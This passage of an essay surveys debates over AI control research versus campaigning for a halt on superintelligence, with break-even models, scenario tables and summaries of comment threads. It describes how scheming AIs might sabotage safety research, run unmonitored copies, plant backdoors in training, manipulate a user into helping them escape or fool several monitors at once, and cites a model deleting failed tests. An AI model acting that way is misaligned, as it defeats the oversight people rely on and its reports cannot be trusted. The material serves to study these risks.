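But on these numbers, money for alignment does eighteen times as much good as money for control, which supports Wentworth's view of where the next billion should go. If every further billion also doubled the odds, alignment would remain the better use of money until the risk from superintelligence had fallen to 10 percent as well, after nearly ten billion dollars. Control still deserves money in the commenter's model because they measure results as shares of humanity's entire future. By that measure, an improvement of one chance in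 two thousand is easily worth a billion dollars. Almost anything else that helps at all would also pass this test, so it is useless to a researcher choosing what to spend a career on.

The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. The table starts with the commenter's numbers and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Survival with no extra money | With $1 billion more for control | With $1 billion more for alignment |
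|---|---|---|---|
| The commenter's numbers | 0.90% | 0.95% | 1.80% |
| The risk from superintelligence is 20%, not 99% | 72% | 76% | 80% |
| Control also lowers the risk from superintelligence to 98.9% | 0.90% | 1.05% | 1.80% |
| Control also raises the risk from superintelligence to 99.1% | 0.90% | 0.86% | 1.80% |

The commenter assumed that money for control has no effect on the danger from superintelligence, but both sides in the thread had reasons to expect an effect. If control stops AIs from sabotaging safety research, it lowers that danger, and a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point nearly triples the benefit of the money. If control makes companies overconfident, an increase of the same size turns the benefit into a loss. Nobody can estimate the effect to within a tenth of a percentage point, so on these numbers the model can't even establish that control does more good than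 harm.

The row with a 20 percent risk from superintelligence helps explain who found Wentworth's argument persuasive. For someone that optimistic, money for control does half as much good as money for alignment, and devoting a fifth of the field's effort to control looks reasonable. But control hardly changes the outcome if you are almost sure that superintelligence would kill everyone. MIRI's leaders roughly hold this view, which is also why they want a halt. People can therefore disagree about the value of control research even when they agree about every control technique.

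### What a pause would change

A commenter raised the objection most favourable to a halt, asking Shlegeris what would stop companies from using the same methods to build superintelligence faster. A company that learns to get reliable research out of its AIs can assign them to alignment, but it earns more money by having them make the next model more capable.

Suppose alignment needs thirty more years of research at human speed and superintelligence needs ten. If controlled AIs make all research ten times faster, alignment takes three years and superintelligence takes one. Alignment still arrives too late, and people have less time to notice. Faster research helps only if it speeds up alignment more than superintelligence, or if something delays superintelligence.

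Shlegeris replied that this objection applies to anything that gives AI developers more options at that stage, though he said this didn't make the objection wrong. He still thought it a good bet to develop methods that let developers get more use out of AI for the same risk. The commenter then raised a hypothetical case that troubled them more, in which scheming was so obvious that it kept companies from using their AIs for research at all. If control researchers solved that problem, the companies would have a stronger incentive to build smarter AIs.

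The commenter thought this objection counted against most alignment plans that don't include getting a pause at some point. A halt campaigner could fully agree, since campaigners think plans without a halt mostly fail. Shlegeris answered that control was a research direction and wasn't presented as a complete plan.

A better answer is that control might speed up safety research more than it speeds up the race. Preventing sabotage helps only the projects that an AI would otherwise have sabotaged, and one participant suggested that a scheming AI would rather withhold effort from safety research than from capabilities research. The critic wasn't convinced, because a superintelligence might destroy an earlier AI as readily as it destroyed humanity, so a scheming AI that couldn't align its successor might also want to slow the race. Someone else pointed out that sabotage of capabilities research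 may be harder to hide because progress there is easier to measure. A model gets worse scores if an AI spoils its training, but a spoiled experiment on whether that model is honest may still produce a normal-looking result. This is a plausible reason to think that control favours safety, but nobody in the thread offered evidence of how large the effect is.

Lucius had argued that control would not let safety research catch up without a pause, but he saw one benefit in it. If safety researchers also used AIs that make science ten times faster, they would at least fall behind more slowly than if only the people building more capable systems used them. He is probably Lucius Bushnaq, who trained as a physicist and works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He was speaking for himself.

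Shlegeris asked Lucius whether things would be even worse if the AIs could deceive their users with impunity, escape or sabotage code, in which case control added value. Lucius replied that he was reinforcing Wentworth's point, and that control could help solve superintelligence alignment only under many conditions that he thought unlikely to hold. Shlegeris was asking whether control improves a bad situation, while Lucius was asking whether the improvement is enough to save anyone.

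This is why Lucius wanted control advocates to adopt a two-part strategy of control and some kind of pause on superintelligence. He thought a pause was one of the main conditions control needed, and advocates who sought one would at least be trying to meet that condition. The advice in Redwood's essay to hold off on wildly superintelligent systems only partly does this, since a company racing its competitors can ignore it.

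In the example with thirty and ten years of research, a pause on superintelligence would let controlled AIs finish the alignment work in three years while work on superintelligence stopped. Control is worth more with a pause than without one, which supports the commenter who said they would want control in either case. But the pause would have to come at the right time. If governments had stopped development at the level of GPT-4, as PauseAI proposed in 2024, there might be no human-level AIs to control. A later pause would leave researchers with useful AIs, but governments would have to tolerate much more dangerous systems first.

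Another commenter saw the same trade-off for people working on the pause itself. They could start now and have more time, or wait for help from controlled AIs and have less time to use it. Most campaigners would readily choose to start now, because they want to prevent companies from building those AIs.

Alex Mallen suggested another way control might encourage caution. AIs between the early stage and superintelligence could produce convincing evidence that racing ahead is dangerous, and people who believed it would act more carefully. Control would help a little by letting researchers do more of the relevant experiments at the right time. One commenter replied that an escaped AI might frighten people more than any experiment, and others worried that control could hide such warning signs.

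### Whether control is coercion

Lucius had also objected that control might mean surveillance and forced labour for large numbers of AIs. The people he was addressing had already encountered the question. Filan's (2024) podcast interview, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, included a chapter titled "Is AI control evil?"

One defender of control was very sympathetic to the concern but thought the techniques themselves were harmless, unless it is wrong to frustrate an AI's desire to take over. For example, a company might have one AI read all the code another AI writes and send anything suspicious to a person. An office worker might find this kind of checking irritating but wouldn't call it slavery.

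That answer covers only the monitoring. Another defender responded to the other half of what Lucius had said, about labour. This defender thought it important to find out what AIs want and to satisfy it where possible, for instance by storing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that people could compensate it later. The defender admitted that it would be "a pretty bad situation" if AIs still didn't want to work for any payment people were able or willing to offer, but didn't think control would make it notably worse. In the defender's view, control would add a means of enforcing contracts and weaken the AIs' negotiating position.

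However, if the interests of AIs matter morally, their weaker negotiating position is a real drawback. A worker who can't leave, strike or hide anything from an employer has little protection against a bad contract. The defender who wanted controlled AIs in both worlds proposed to pay them for their work and to promise them massive rewards once people had solved the main safety problems, but added that somebody still had to work out how to make such a promise credible to an AI.

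## Early 2025: the argument that AI control makes a halt less likely

Wentworth thought AI control did little about the largest danger. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, suspected that it could increase the danger, because the public won't see small AI disasters if companies prevent them. He had drafted *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), which he called mostly a guess, before Wentworth's post appeared.

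Kulveit hoped that frightening accidents would lead humanity to take some kind of serious action. A halt would be one such action, so his argument gives campaigners a reason to oppose control even if it works as designed. However, he was not writing for a campaign group, and his post does not ask for a halt.

### Small disasters as warnings

Kulveit thinks control will hardly matter if alignment research goes reasonably well. If that research fails, some AIs will try to seize power, and somebody will have to stop them. He expects that society would usually manage this without control, because it already resists takeover by any single actor. It isn't easy, for instance, to overthrow the Chinese government. An AI that tried something similar and failed would do moderate damage, and people would then work harder to prevent anything worse. He argues that control would prevent this survivable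 failure but not a later attempt by an AI clever enough to get past it.

In the comments, he compared this to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one, five or ten years, but not the one that comes every fifty. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have without the dam.

Kulveit expected a company that had stopped an attack to issue a bland statement that its safety systems had performed as designed. It could publish the details, but he thought the full story might destroy the company. He also pointed to aviation, where people often knew about a hazard but governments acted effectively only after passengers had died.

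Other people who want stronger policy also expect a disaster to create the chance for it. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about token gestures toward safety, urges readers to prepare for a sudden shift in what is politically possible, most plausibly after an AI disaster.

Yudkowsky and Soares also want a halt, but they don't count on such a disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that people could learn from. Any warning would come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to create a plague, for example, AI companies might argue that they had to quickly build an AI to defend against plagues. A campaigner who believes this has little reason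 to mind if AI control prevents a warning.

A commenter under Wentworth's post shared Kulveit's worry but was "not against control work, just conflicted". A defender of control answered that alignment research also prevents small disasters, and that control might catch an AI misbehaving. The commenter conceded both points, at least for research that only makes today's chatbots behave, but didn't predict whether control would provide time to solve the real problem or hide it until it was too late.

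Kulveit had anticipated the comparison with alignment research. He thought some methods were more likely than others to keep working on more capable AIs, and he exempted containment based on formal methods or theory from his argument. Losing a warning matters less if the method that prevented the small disaster will also prevent the large one.

### Which disasters would control prevent?

Greenblatt replied that the concern was real, but he doubted that it made control harmful overall. He expected efforts to detect misbehaviour to produce more evidence of misalignment, and so make a useful response more likely. He thought it would be surprising if the best way to get that evidence was to avoid looking for it, let AIs escape or sabotage things, and hope that the damage provoked a response without making extinction much more likely.

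Greenblatt then asked Kulveit which events he had in mind. Control would have to prevent them, and they would have to provoke a strong response to misalignment with so little risk of extinction that the warning was worth it. Greenblatt's best example was a weak AI that escapes and gains some influence, doing obvious damage on the way, with almost no chance of taking over. He found this unlikely because an AI with long-term plans would do better to wait until it could win.

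Such an AI could also act more quietly, by running an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's computers or putting back doors into the training of future models. Greenblatt argued that the public would never notice these things in progress and that, without control, the company would probably not catch them either, so control would not be preventing a warning.

Kulveit cited Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, as an example. Sydney alarmed people outside the industry and attracted supporters who wanted to free it. He guessed that proper control would have prevented this. Greenblatt said that almost any effort to manage the chatbot's behaviour would have prevented it too, and he doubted that Sydney had done much to motivate a response.

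Kulveit also imagined an AI persuading a powerful user that it was uniquely useful to them and in danger of deletion, so that the user helped it escape. He thought seeking power invisibly was much harder than seeking it visibly, and that even quite clever AIs would make mistakes. He expected that people would probably work out afterwards what had happened if there were no control, but that with control only more intelligent and sneakier AIs would succeed.

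The two men also meant different things by catching an AI. Greenblatt agreed that he meant the company catching it. Kulveit expected the company to carry on anyway, and asked whether Greenblatt thought any laboratory would shut down after finding that its new model had sabotaged its work. The conflicted commenter under Wentworth's post had mentioned an "unfortunately convincing" argument, by either Shlegeris or Greenblatt, that a company might keep using a model it had caught trying to do very bad things. So control researchers had themselves given a reason to doubt that private evidence would be enough to make a company stop.

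Greenblatt is persuasive about sabotage inside a company, since people can't react to sabotage they haven't noticed. But his reply doesn't show that a government would hear about what the company found. A law requiring companies to publish such incidents would help, though a foiled attempt might still frighten people less than a real disaster.

They also disagreed about what accidents to expect. Kulveit expected them to range smoothly from trivial to fatal, with control removing the small and medium ones. Greenblatt didn't expect public accidents, especially deadly ones, until it was too late, though he wrote this the year before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Another commenter thought society would hardly react to strange incidents but would respond to mass job losses, and that by then the AIs would either be aligned well enough or have already taken over.

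One critic called it "naïvely evil" to knowingly let a medium-sized catastrophe happen. Kulveit answered that he wasn't asking anyone to create warnings deliberately, but the critic had accused him of choosing not to prevent them. In the critic's version of the dam analogy, houses already stand by the river, and Kulveit lets them flood because he expects other people to build more.

The commenter also asked whether Kulveit would support publishing the weights of a human-level AI, so that anyone could run it. If escapes are useful warnings, publication should lead to many of them. The commenter saw a coherent case for this but expected it to kill a great many people. It would also make slowing down nearly impossible, since anyone could use the published AI to do AI research. This matters to halt campaigners because a disaster that spreads a dangerous AI around the world may persuade governments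 to act just as it becomes too late to enforce a halt.

### Plans for companies that won't wait

Kulveit worried about what companies would keep secret. Published fallback plans, two of which had appeared in January 2025, raise a different political worry because officials may read them and conclude that the experts can cope without a halt.

Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, but he wrote *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) as a personal opinion. He imagined a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow his advice as long as it didn't delay the company by more than three months. He assumed that nobody would stop racing and that there would be no major treaty. He called these assumptions conservative, meaning that a plan should still work if they proved true.

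Hobbhahn expected a catastrophe unless companies achieved at least two things. They had to stop thieves from stealing a model's weights and the model from copying itself outside the company. They also had to ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research, perhaps tenfold, wasn't scheming successfully. That AI could then do perhaps a century's worth of human safety research in under a year and help make its successor safe.

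His most urgent measures began with keeping the AI's written reasoning readable and honest, so that monitors could check it for signs of scheming. For this he would accept double the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost when the stakes were high. If the reasoning became unreadable, companies would have to rely mainly on control methods that don't need it. The urgent measures also included much better tests for scheming and strong security. A second group included better alignment training and a culture in which a company's leaders agreed in advance what evidence would make them pause.

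Hobbhahn compared his plan to asking whether a car could at least have brakes, before anyone had considered seatbelts or airbags. He did not estimate the remaining risk, but said a better plan would state how much risk to expect and how much to accept. One reader pointed out a risk that he had implicitly accepted. His minimum for security was level four on a five-level scale, and the reader expected that the most capable states could still steal the model weights at that level if they made it a top priority.

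Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, assumed even less cooperation. He described a hypothetical company that talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Only ten of its staff are really concerned, and they have perhaps 3 percent of its computing power and little political influence. Their safety measures must use few resources and hardly inconvenience anyone else, or the company will remove them. They could, for example, build a complicated monitoring system as long as they ran it themselves.

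He contrasted this with a cautious developer that wants less than a 1 percent chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if the AIs try hard to defeat its safeguards. He expected competition would probably prevent companies from meeting this standard. He did not estimate the risk in the scenario with ten people, but said they could reduce it substantially and that "ten is much better than zero".

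Some campaigners reject planning around dates. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post promoting PauseAI, recommends a demand that makes sense however fast AI develops, and tells readers to call their representatives. A commenter partly agreed, but thought the mistake was to plan around a single year instead of a range of possibilities. Hobbhahn and Shlegeris can similarly defend their plans by arguing that a reasonably likely bad scenario needs a plan, even if people are also trying to prevent it.

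### Whether the plans make catastrophe seem normal

Nobody commenting on these two plans objected outright that they made a high risk of catastrophe seem normal. Akash came closest when he said that Hobbhahn's assumption that governments wouldn't react in time was reasonable but left out work that could make them react. He suggested demonstrating dangerous abilities, explaining misalignment to senior officials and preparing proposals for governments that suddenly became worried. He noted that ChatGPT had surprised many people by drawing in the US government, and that the 11 September attacks had led to the Patriot Act.

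Akash added that this wasn't really a criticism, and Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see a detailed plan centred on governments. Another commenter said such a plan should include pushing for an AI safety treaty, because a sudden increase in government involvement would create an opportunity for one. Someone else suggested using control on weaker AIs while governments and companies enforced a rule against vastly superhuman ones. Hobbhahn's plan could be combined with either idea, but the company he imagines would be poorly suited to both because it won't wait more than three months.

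One reader had the opposite complaint, that Hobbhahn showed too much "doom mentality". The reader didn't believe that leaving out any one of Hobbhahn's essential measures would very likely bring catastrophe. Hobbhahn conceded the point. He said he had meant that leaving one out would clearly create more risk than he was willing to take, or thought humanity should take. He put that threshold far below certain catastrophe but didn't specify it.

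Most of the objections in the comments on *Ten people on the inside* were practical. Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, thought almost every useful safety measure would make somebody's work harder, with a partial exception for checking AI activity after the fact. He also expected the ten people to get about 0.3 percent of the computing power rather than 3 percent.

One commenter asked whether the post implied that fewer safety staff should quit in protest, a question more relevant to a halt. Shlegeris answered that most of the former staff he had spoken to hadn't publicly criticised their companies, and that he usually advised people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. Another commenter counted about six people who had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. If people like them stay, the company may become safer, but the public won't hear their warnings.

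Shlegeris's plan could also produce warnings. The first task he listed for the ten people was building concrete evidence of risk to increase the political will to reduce it. One commenter pointed out that an irresponsible company might forbid them to publish this evidence, and another suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks. Ellen had called whistleblowing the crux when he argued against safety jobs at AI companies.

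The normalisation objection appears more directly in criticism of the companies. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that the companies' roadmaps never say, "This is a bad plan that has an unacceptably high risk of killing everyone." It also calls on the companies to say they would support a global halt. Otherwise, it argues, they hide how hard alignment is, the wider world doesn't take the risk seriously, and coordination becomes harder.

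OpenAI's 2025 statement "How we think about safety and alignment" drew a similar criticism. A commenter under Kulveit's post thought the statement's wording would let OpenAI keep using models it knew were scheming, under tight restrictions. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published on MIRI's site, argued that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that.

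The two January plans are less open to this charge than a company's roadmap. Hobbhahn wrote that his suggestions weren't anywhere near sufficient, and Redwood's copy of Shlegeris's post is subtitled "A scary scenario that's worth planning for". Neither author says in his post that the risk is acceptable. But neither calls for a halt there, and an official could hear that a plan exists without hearing about its author's doubts.

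### A break-even calculation

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *h* be the chance of a halt, *s* the chance that humanity survives with a halt, and *n* the chance that it survives without one. If there is no fallback plan, the overall chance of survival is *hs* + (1 − *h*)*n*.

Suppose a fallback raises *n* by *g* but lowers *h* by *d*. The chance of survival becomes (*h* − *d*)*s* + (1 − *h* + *d*)(*n* + *g*). This is greater than the first expression, meaning the fallback helps, when (1 − *h* + *d*)*g* is greater than *d*(*s* − *n*). The left side is the gain in worlds without a halt, and the right side is the loss from making a halt less likely.

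If the chance of a halt is 10 percent, and the chance of survival is 80 percent with a halt and 30 percent without one, the overall chance of survival is 35 percent. The table shows how a fallback plan changes that figure.

| Gain in survival without a halt (*g*) | Change in the chance of a halt | Change in overall survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Falls by 2 points | Rises by 3.6 points |
| 0.5 points | Falls by 2 points | Falls by about 0.5 points |
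| 5 points | Falls by 10 points, to zero | No change |
| 0.5 points | Rises by 2 points | Rises by about 1.4 points |

With these numbers, a fallback that adds five points is worth having unless it eliminates the chance of a halt. If it lowers that chance by two points, a gain of about 1.1 points offsets the loss.

Kulveit's argument implies that *d* is positive. He also doubts that control adds much to *g*, because he is sceptical about getting useful alignment work out of scheming AIs. Greenblatt thinks *g* is substantial and that control is more likely to produce evidence than to suppress it, which could make *d* negative. If *d* is negative, even a very weak fallback is worthwhile, as the last row shows.

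Wentworth's argument that control addresses the wrong risk is mainly a reason to think *g* is small. Nielsen argued in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If so, *g* could be negative. The complaint that fallback plans make the danger seem normal is about *d*.

MIRI's leaders would put *n*, the chance of survival without a halt, much lower than 30 percent. If it were 2 percent and the other numbers were unchanged, a fallback that lowered the chance of a halt by two percentage points would have to raise *n* by about 1.7 points to compensate, nearly doubling it. But a fallback can't lower the chance of a halt below zero, which limits how much harm campaigners who are pessimistic about politics can attribute to this effect. If the chance of a halt is only 1 percent, losing all of it lowers the overall chance of survival by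 half a point when *s* is 80 percent and *n* is 30.

The value of *d* also depends on what else the researchers do. In November 2026, Redwood Research published a post by two researchers who wanted limits, perhaps set by legislation, on the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. Work like this could make a halt more likely even if control research by itself made one less likely.

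Nobody has measured *d* or established whether it is positive or negative. An experiment could test whether people who read a fallback plan become less willing to support a halt, but it could not show what governments would have done after a disaster that control prevented.

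## May to September 2025: MIRI's case for a halt and its answer to control researchers

MIRI's technical governance team did some fallback planning, although campaigners who think such plans make a halt less likely have a reason to avoid it. In May, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) set out about 400 research questions, many of them about a world in which governments leave AI companies alone or join the race themselves. Barnett and Scher wrote on behalf of their team, not MIRI as a whole.

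### Four ways the world might respond to AI

In the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, countries build an off switch and later use it to bring about a halt. Governments would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer. They would then pause dangerous development for months or years while they agreed on inspections and penalties. A moratorium would follow and could last for decades or centuries, though an international project might carefully continue some research during it. Governments would lift the moratorium only when they had good reason to believe advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

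In the US national project, the American government takes over domestic AI development and races to build superintelligence before its rivals. It uses AIs as researchers to speed up the work, then uses its lead to stop everyone else's projects. Barnett and Scher list seven possible failures that the project has to avoid, including war with China, theft of the technology by terrorists, misalignment, and an AI-assisted seizure of power at home.

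The light-touch scenario resembles the world of 2025, with private companies in charge and little regulation. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because governments will want more say as AI becomes important to their armed forces. They also expect companies to release very capable models openly. They are pessimistic about some people's hope that better defensive technology would make such releases safe, because biological weapons look much easier to build than to defend against.

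The last scenario is the threat of sabotage, in which the United States and China hold each other back by threatening to attack each other's AI projects. For this to work, each project must be secure enough to keep terrorists out, but not so secure that a rival government can't see what is going on and interfere.

Barnett and Scher rated each scenario on four dangers. One was "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

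| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher call every scenario except the halt "reckless and dangerous". Their ratings are judgements that follow mostly from how they describe the scenarios, so the first row shows how safe they think a halt would be if governments achieved one, without counting the risk of campaigning for a halt and failing. They list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, and they admit that governments currently lack the will for it. For now they mainly ask governments to keep the option open.

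### Research for a world without a halt

Barnett and Scher refuse to endorse the national project, but they think the US government may well pursue it, so they look for ways to make it "marginally safer". Among the questions they mark as especially important are which research the project should have ready for AIs to do once they can automate safety research, and what safety plan would let a project either build aligned AI or notice in time that its approach was too dangerous. Answering these questions would amount to writing a fallback plan.

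They discuss AI control at several points. They describe a misaligned AI as an insider threat, like an employee secretly working for someone else, and suggest that defences against it might resemble those that control researchers recommend. They ask how a project could stop its AIs from manipulating the people who supervise them, what a company should do when it catches an AI scheming, and how the incident could serve as a warning to the government and the rest of the world. Greenblatt and Kulveit had argued about such a case a few months earlier, when Kulveit doubted that any company would stop.

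Barnett and Scher share Kulveit's hope that a warning could lead to a halt, but they point out that this works only if humanity survives the emergency. They ask how researchers could stage safe but convincing demonstrations instead of waiting for an accident, so that the first warning doesn't come from an AI nobody can stop. For instance, a company might give a model an apparent chance to escape inside a sealed test environment and publish what the model does. Control researchers run similar experiments.

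Barnett and Scher also see a use for control during the halt. People could keep running some AIs that pose very little risk, and control schemes are one line of research that could help identify them. Barnett and Scher think future AIs might even help with the safety research, if people had strong reasons to trust them.

Much of the other work would help with either a race or a halt. If a company protects its model weights from theft, fewer groups can build frontier AI, so fewer have to agree to stop. If a national project absorbs its domestic rivals, the government has fewer projects to shut down. Barnett and Scher hope that such a project might decide its own strategy was too dangerous and enforce a halt instead. But some measures that would concentrate AI development in one country would also speed it up, and Barnett and Scher ask which would not.

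So at least two of MIRI's researchers do plan for failure. They also invite others to work on these questions, because their own team can answer only a few.

### Why MIRI doesn't trust AI to solve alignment

A more official text, MIRI's *The Problem*, appeared on the institute's website in February 2025 and on LessWrong that August. Bensinger wrote most of it, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. It is an introduction for newcomers and has only two sentences on plans to align superintelligence with the help of unaligned AIs. MIRI calls these plans "unsound" and refers readers to a paper it published in 2024, *Misalignment and Catastrophe*, on the hazards of giving unaligned AIs work as complex as alignment research.

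Like Wentworth, MIRI argues that rewarding an AI for answers people rate highly stops working when people can't fully understand the answers, which could easily be the case with an alignment proposal. Penalising an AI for dangerous-looking thoughts may teach it to hide them. MIRI also argues that testing an AI's behaviour is little help, just as you can't learn whether somebody would abuse high office by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching.

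MIRI also doubts that people could organise the work. It thinks even a well-funded crash programme on alignment would probably fail to pick out a solution that didn't kill everyone. The programme would need experts willing to reject every proposal, and leaders able to recognise those experts among many people with reasons to exaggerate. If MIRI is right that such people are scarce, automated researchers could make the shortage worse by producing, say, a thousand proposals a day for the few good judges to assess.

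MIRI doesn't discuss AI control by name in the essay, but one of its arguments applies to control directly. MIRI argues that discovering an AI is dangerous doesn't make it safe, and that a cautious company that stops at that point does nothing to prevent a careless one from going ahead. Control could help a company discover the danger and survive it, but couldn't make its competitors stop, which is why MIRI wants governments involved. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if there is no aggressive policy response.

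### The stage that Shlegeris thought was missing

MIRI had written that once an AI can do something at all, it very soon does it far better than any human. Greenblatt asked for evidence. A commenter, probably from MIRI because they were considering how to rewrite the passage, conceded that it was hyperbolic. For example, chess programs comparable to human players existed in the mid-1960s but took about forty years to become seriously superhuman.

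Shlegeris thought a rewrite would change more than the tone. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering and computer security existed for several years before anything wildly superhuman, he argued, it would be much more obvious by then that AI was a huge deal. Researchers could study these AIs to learn when dangerous misalignment appears, and try out remedies. They could also have the AIs work on alignment, or give them jobs they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. Such AIs might well be misaligned, but people could probably control them. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 percent. He complained that MIRI had exaggerated on the point where other safety researchers disagreed with it most.

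The commenter who was considering the rewrite replied, "We agree that doing Control research is important", and added that a gradual transition would give it a better chance of working. But they were more pessimistic about researchers making the necessary breakthroughs in time, and asked whether three years with AIs near human level would change the conclusion. One critic answered that, after thinking it through, they thought those three years would make a takeover three times less likely.

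Someone who had helped edit the essay was less accommodating, and thought the people who wanted to use the window were too confident about what it would be like. They had many stories about how humanity might get through, but the editor thought the stories were likely to fail together, so adding up their chances was misleading. For example, if AIs turn out to be bad at judging alignment research, then using them to solve alignment and using them to check the solution both fail.

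Even so, the editor wrote, "I support Redwood's work", and only wished that it weren't necessary. The editor objected to putting the window in an introduction for the public, because readers might conclude that some geniuses elsewhere were taking care of the problem, as people sometimes do about climate change. This is the same worry about normalisation, raised here by a supporter of the research.

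Shlegeris replied that he wasn't asking MIRI to change its recommendation. He compared the essay to a warning that America will be invaded on the east coast, written by someone who thinks a west coast invasion is just as likely. Either invasion might call for a larger army, but readers couldn't judge the argument if the writer described only one. The editor thought this objection mattered greatly to Shlegeris and hardly at all to the intended audience. In a comment on *The Problem*, a self-described "outlier" among MIRI's staff, who had worked closely on the piece, said that MIRI was answering the strongest counterarguments in a separate resource, already about 200,000 words long. It would mainly explain why Soares rejected them.

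Another commenter thought there was about a 60 percent chance that AIs wouldn't generally scheme until somewhat after they had overtaken the best human experts. They gave about a 35 percent chance that this would happen and that people would also successfully hand alignment over to AIs, which implies a roughly 58 percent chance of a successful handover if the AIs aren't scheming. The editor asked what would keep AI at that level long enough, said it sounded like either a pause or a natural barrier to progress, and thought this was the hardest moment to get a pause.

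### Yudkowsky's dragons

Yudkowsky joined the discussion to argue that a gradual transition would not solve the problem. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. The citizens can learn a lot from the baby dragon, but once it is grown they have to be right the first time about how an adult behaves. He argued that this holds whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years, and whether there is one dragon or a hundred, because at some point people have to apply what they learned when mistakes were survivable to a situation where a mistake would be fatal.

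Shlegeris agreed that nobody could avoid all risk in that step, but said Yudkowsky was making the stronger claim that it would probably fail. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so he thought Yudkowsky had to show why this case is different by saying what changes when AIs become able to take over.

Shlegeris thought the important question was whether AIs would start wanting to take over before or after they became able to. If they became far more capable than people without wanting to, people would have very capable helpers that weren't plotting against them. If they wanted to while they were still weak, researchers could catch them trying and test ways to prevent it. The worst case was that both would happen at about the same time, and he saw no strong argument that they would. He called his own arguments plausible rather than robust.

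Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example in which 24 things change between AIs that can't kill everyone and AIs that can. People notice 12 from early signs, and they anticipate another 6 and deliberately produce them in experiments. The last 6 come as a surprise, and a third of the solutions that worked in the laboratory fail, at which point, he concluded, "you're dead".

A commenter objected that two thirds might be plenty if the safeguards were redundant. If several monitors watch an AI and any one of them can get it shut off, the AI has to fool them all. With three safeguards that each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving the surprises, the chance of success is 8 in 27 (about 30 percent) if all three have to work, but 26 in 27 (about 96 percent) if one is enough. Control measures can often back each other up in this way, so Yudkowsky's arithmetic counts more against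 alignment than against control. However, a very intelligent AI might find a single trick that fools every monitor, and then the chance is back to two in three at best.

Shlegeris and Yudkowsky were also answering different questions. Shlegeris was asking what careful people could learn if AI improved slowly, though he expected real companies to be "wildly more reckless". Yudkowsky was interested only in what would really happen. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was already deleting tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code, and that nobody had halted development to solve the problem first. Shlegeris thought this was a poor example of a surprise, since people had predicted such cheating for years.

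Yudkowsky then conceded that if optimists really could find a good solution with a couple more years of testing, humanity might be able to gain those years with something less drastic than a worldwide shutdown. He considered the point moot because he believed Anthropic would fail with or without the extra time. But the concession means that his case for a long halt depends on his technical pessimism. Someone who shares only his low opinion of the companies might reasonably settle for a shorter delay.

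### MacAskill's objection to promoting a ban

When Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared in September 2025, the debate shifted from whether control helps to whether campaigning for a long ban does harm. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, criticized the book in a short review on social media. Bensinger responded on the Effective Altruism Forum, and MacAskill replied there.

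MacAskill thought reasonable estimates of the risk of an AI takeover ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he put his own between 1 and 10 percent. He wanted people to try "everything and the kitchen sink", meaning many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow AI development at its most dangerous stage. He feared that promoting a decades-long ban would draw people away from the easier measures. He also worried that it might lead them to accept bad tradeoffs, such as concentrating AI development so heavily that whoever ran it could seize power. Others, he thought, might decide that the ban would never happen and that nothing was worth doing.

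MacAskill's evidence for the last fear was one conversation. He had tried to persuade somebody who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety and already took the risk of a takeover seriously. This person assumed that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill guessed that an article Yudkowsky had written for *TIME* was largely responsible. A single donor can matter a lot in a small field, but the story doesn't show how often this happens, or how many other people the same article persuaded to help. MacAskill was unsure whether the book's message did more good than harm.

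One supporter of a pause replied that the easier wins weren't wins, because they were unlikely to bring the risk below even 50 percent. The supporter was also appalled that anyone who took the danger seriously could dismiss a halt as a dumb idea, and wrote that "we have to try" whether or not a halt was realistic.

Reversing the earlier break-even calculation shows what divides them. Suppose campaigning raises the chance of a halt from 10 to 12 percent, but lowers the chance of survival without a halt by drawing people away from other work. If humanity's chance of survival is 80 percent with a halt and 30 percent without one, the campaign does more good than harm as long as it lowers the second figure by less than about 1.1 percentage points. If the figures are 98 and 95 percent, which is closer to MacAskill's outlook, the limit is about 0.07 points, and discouraging a few donors could plausibly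 do that much damage.

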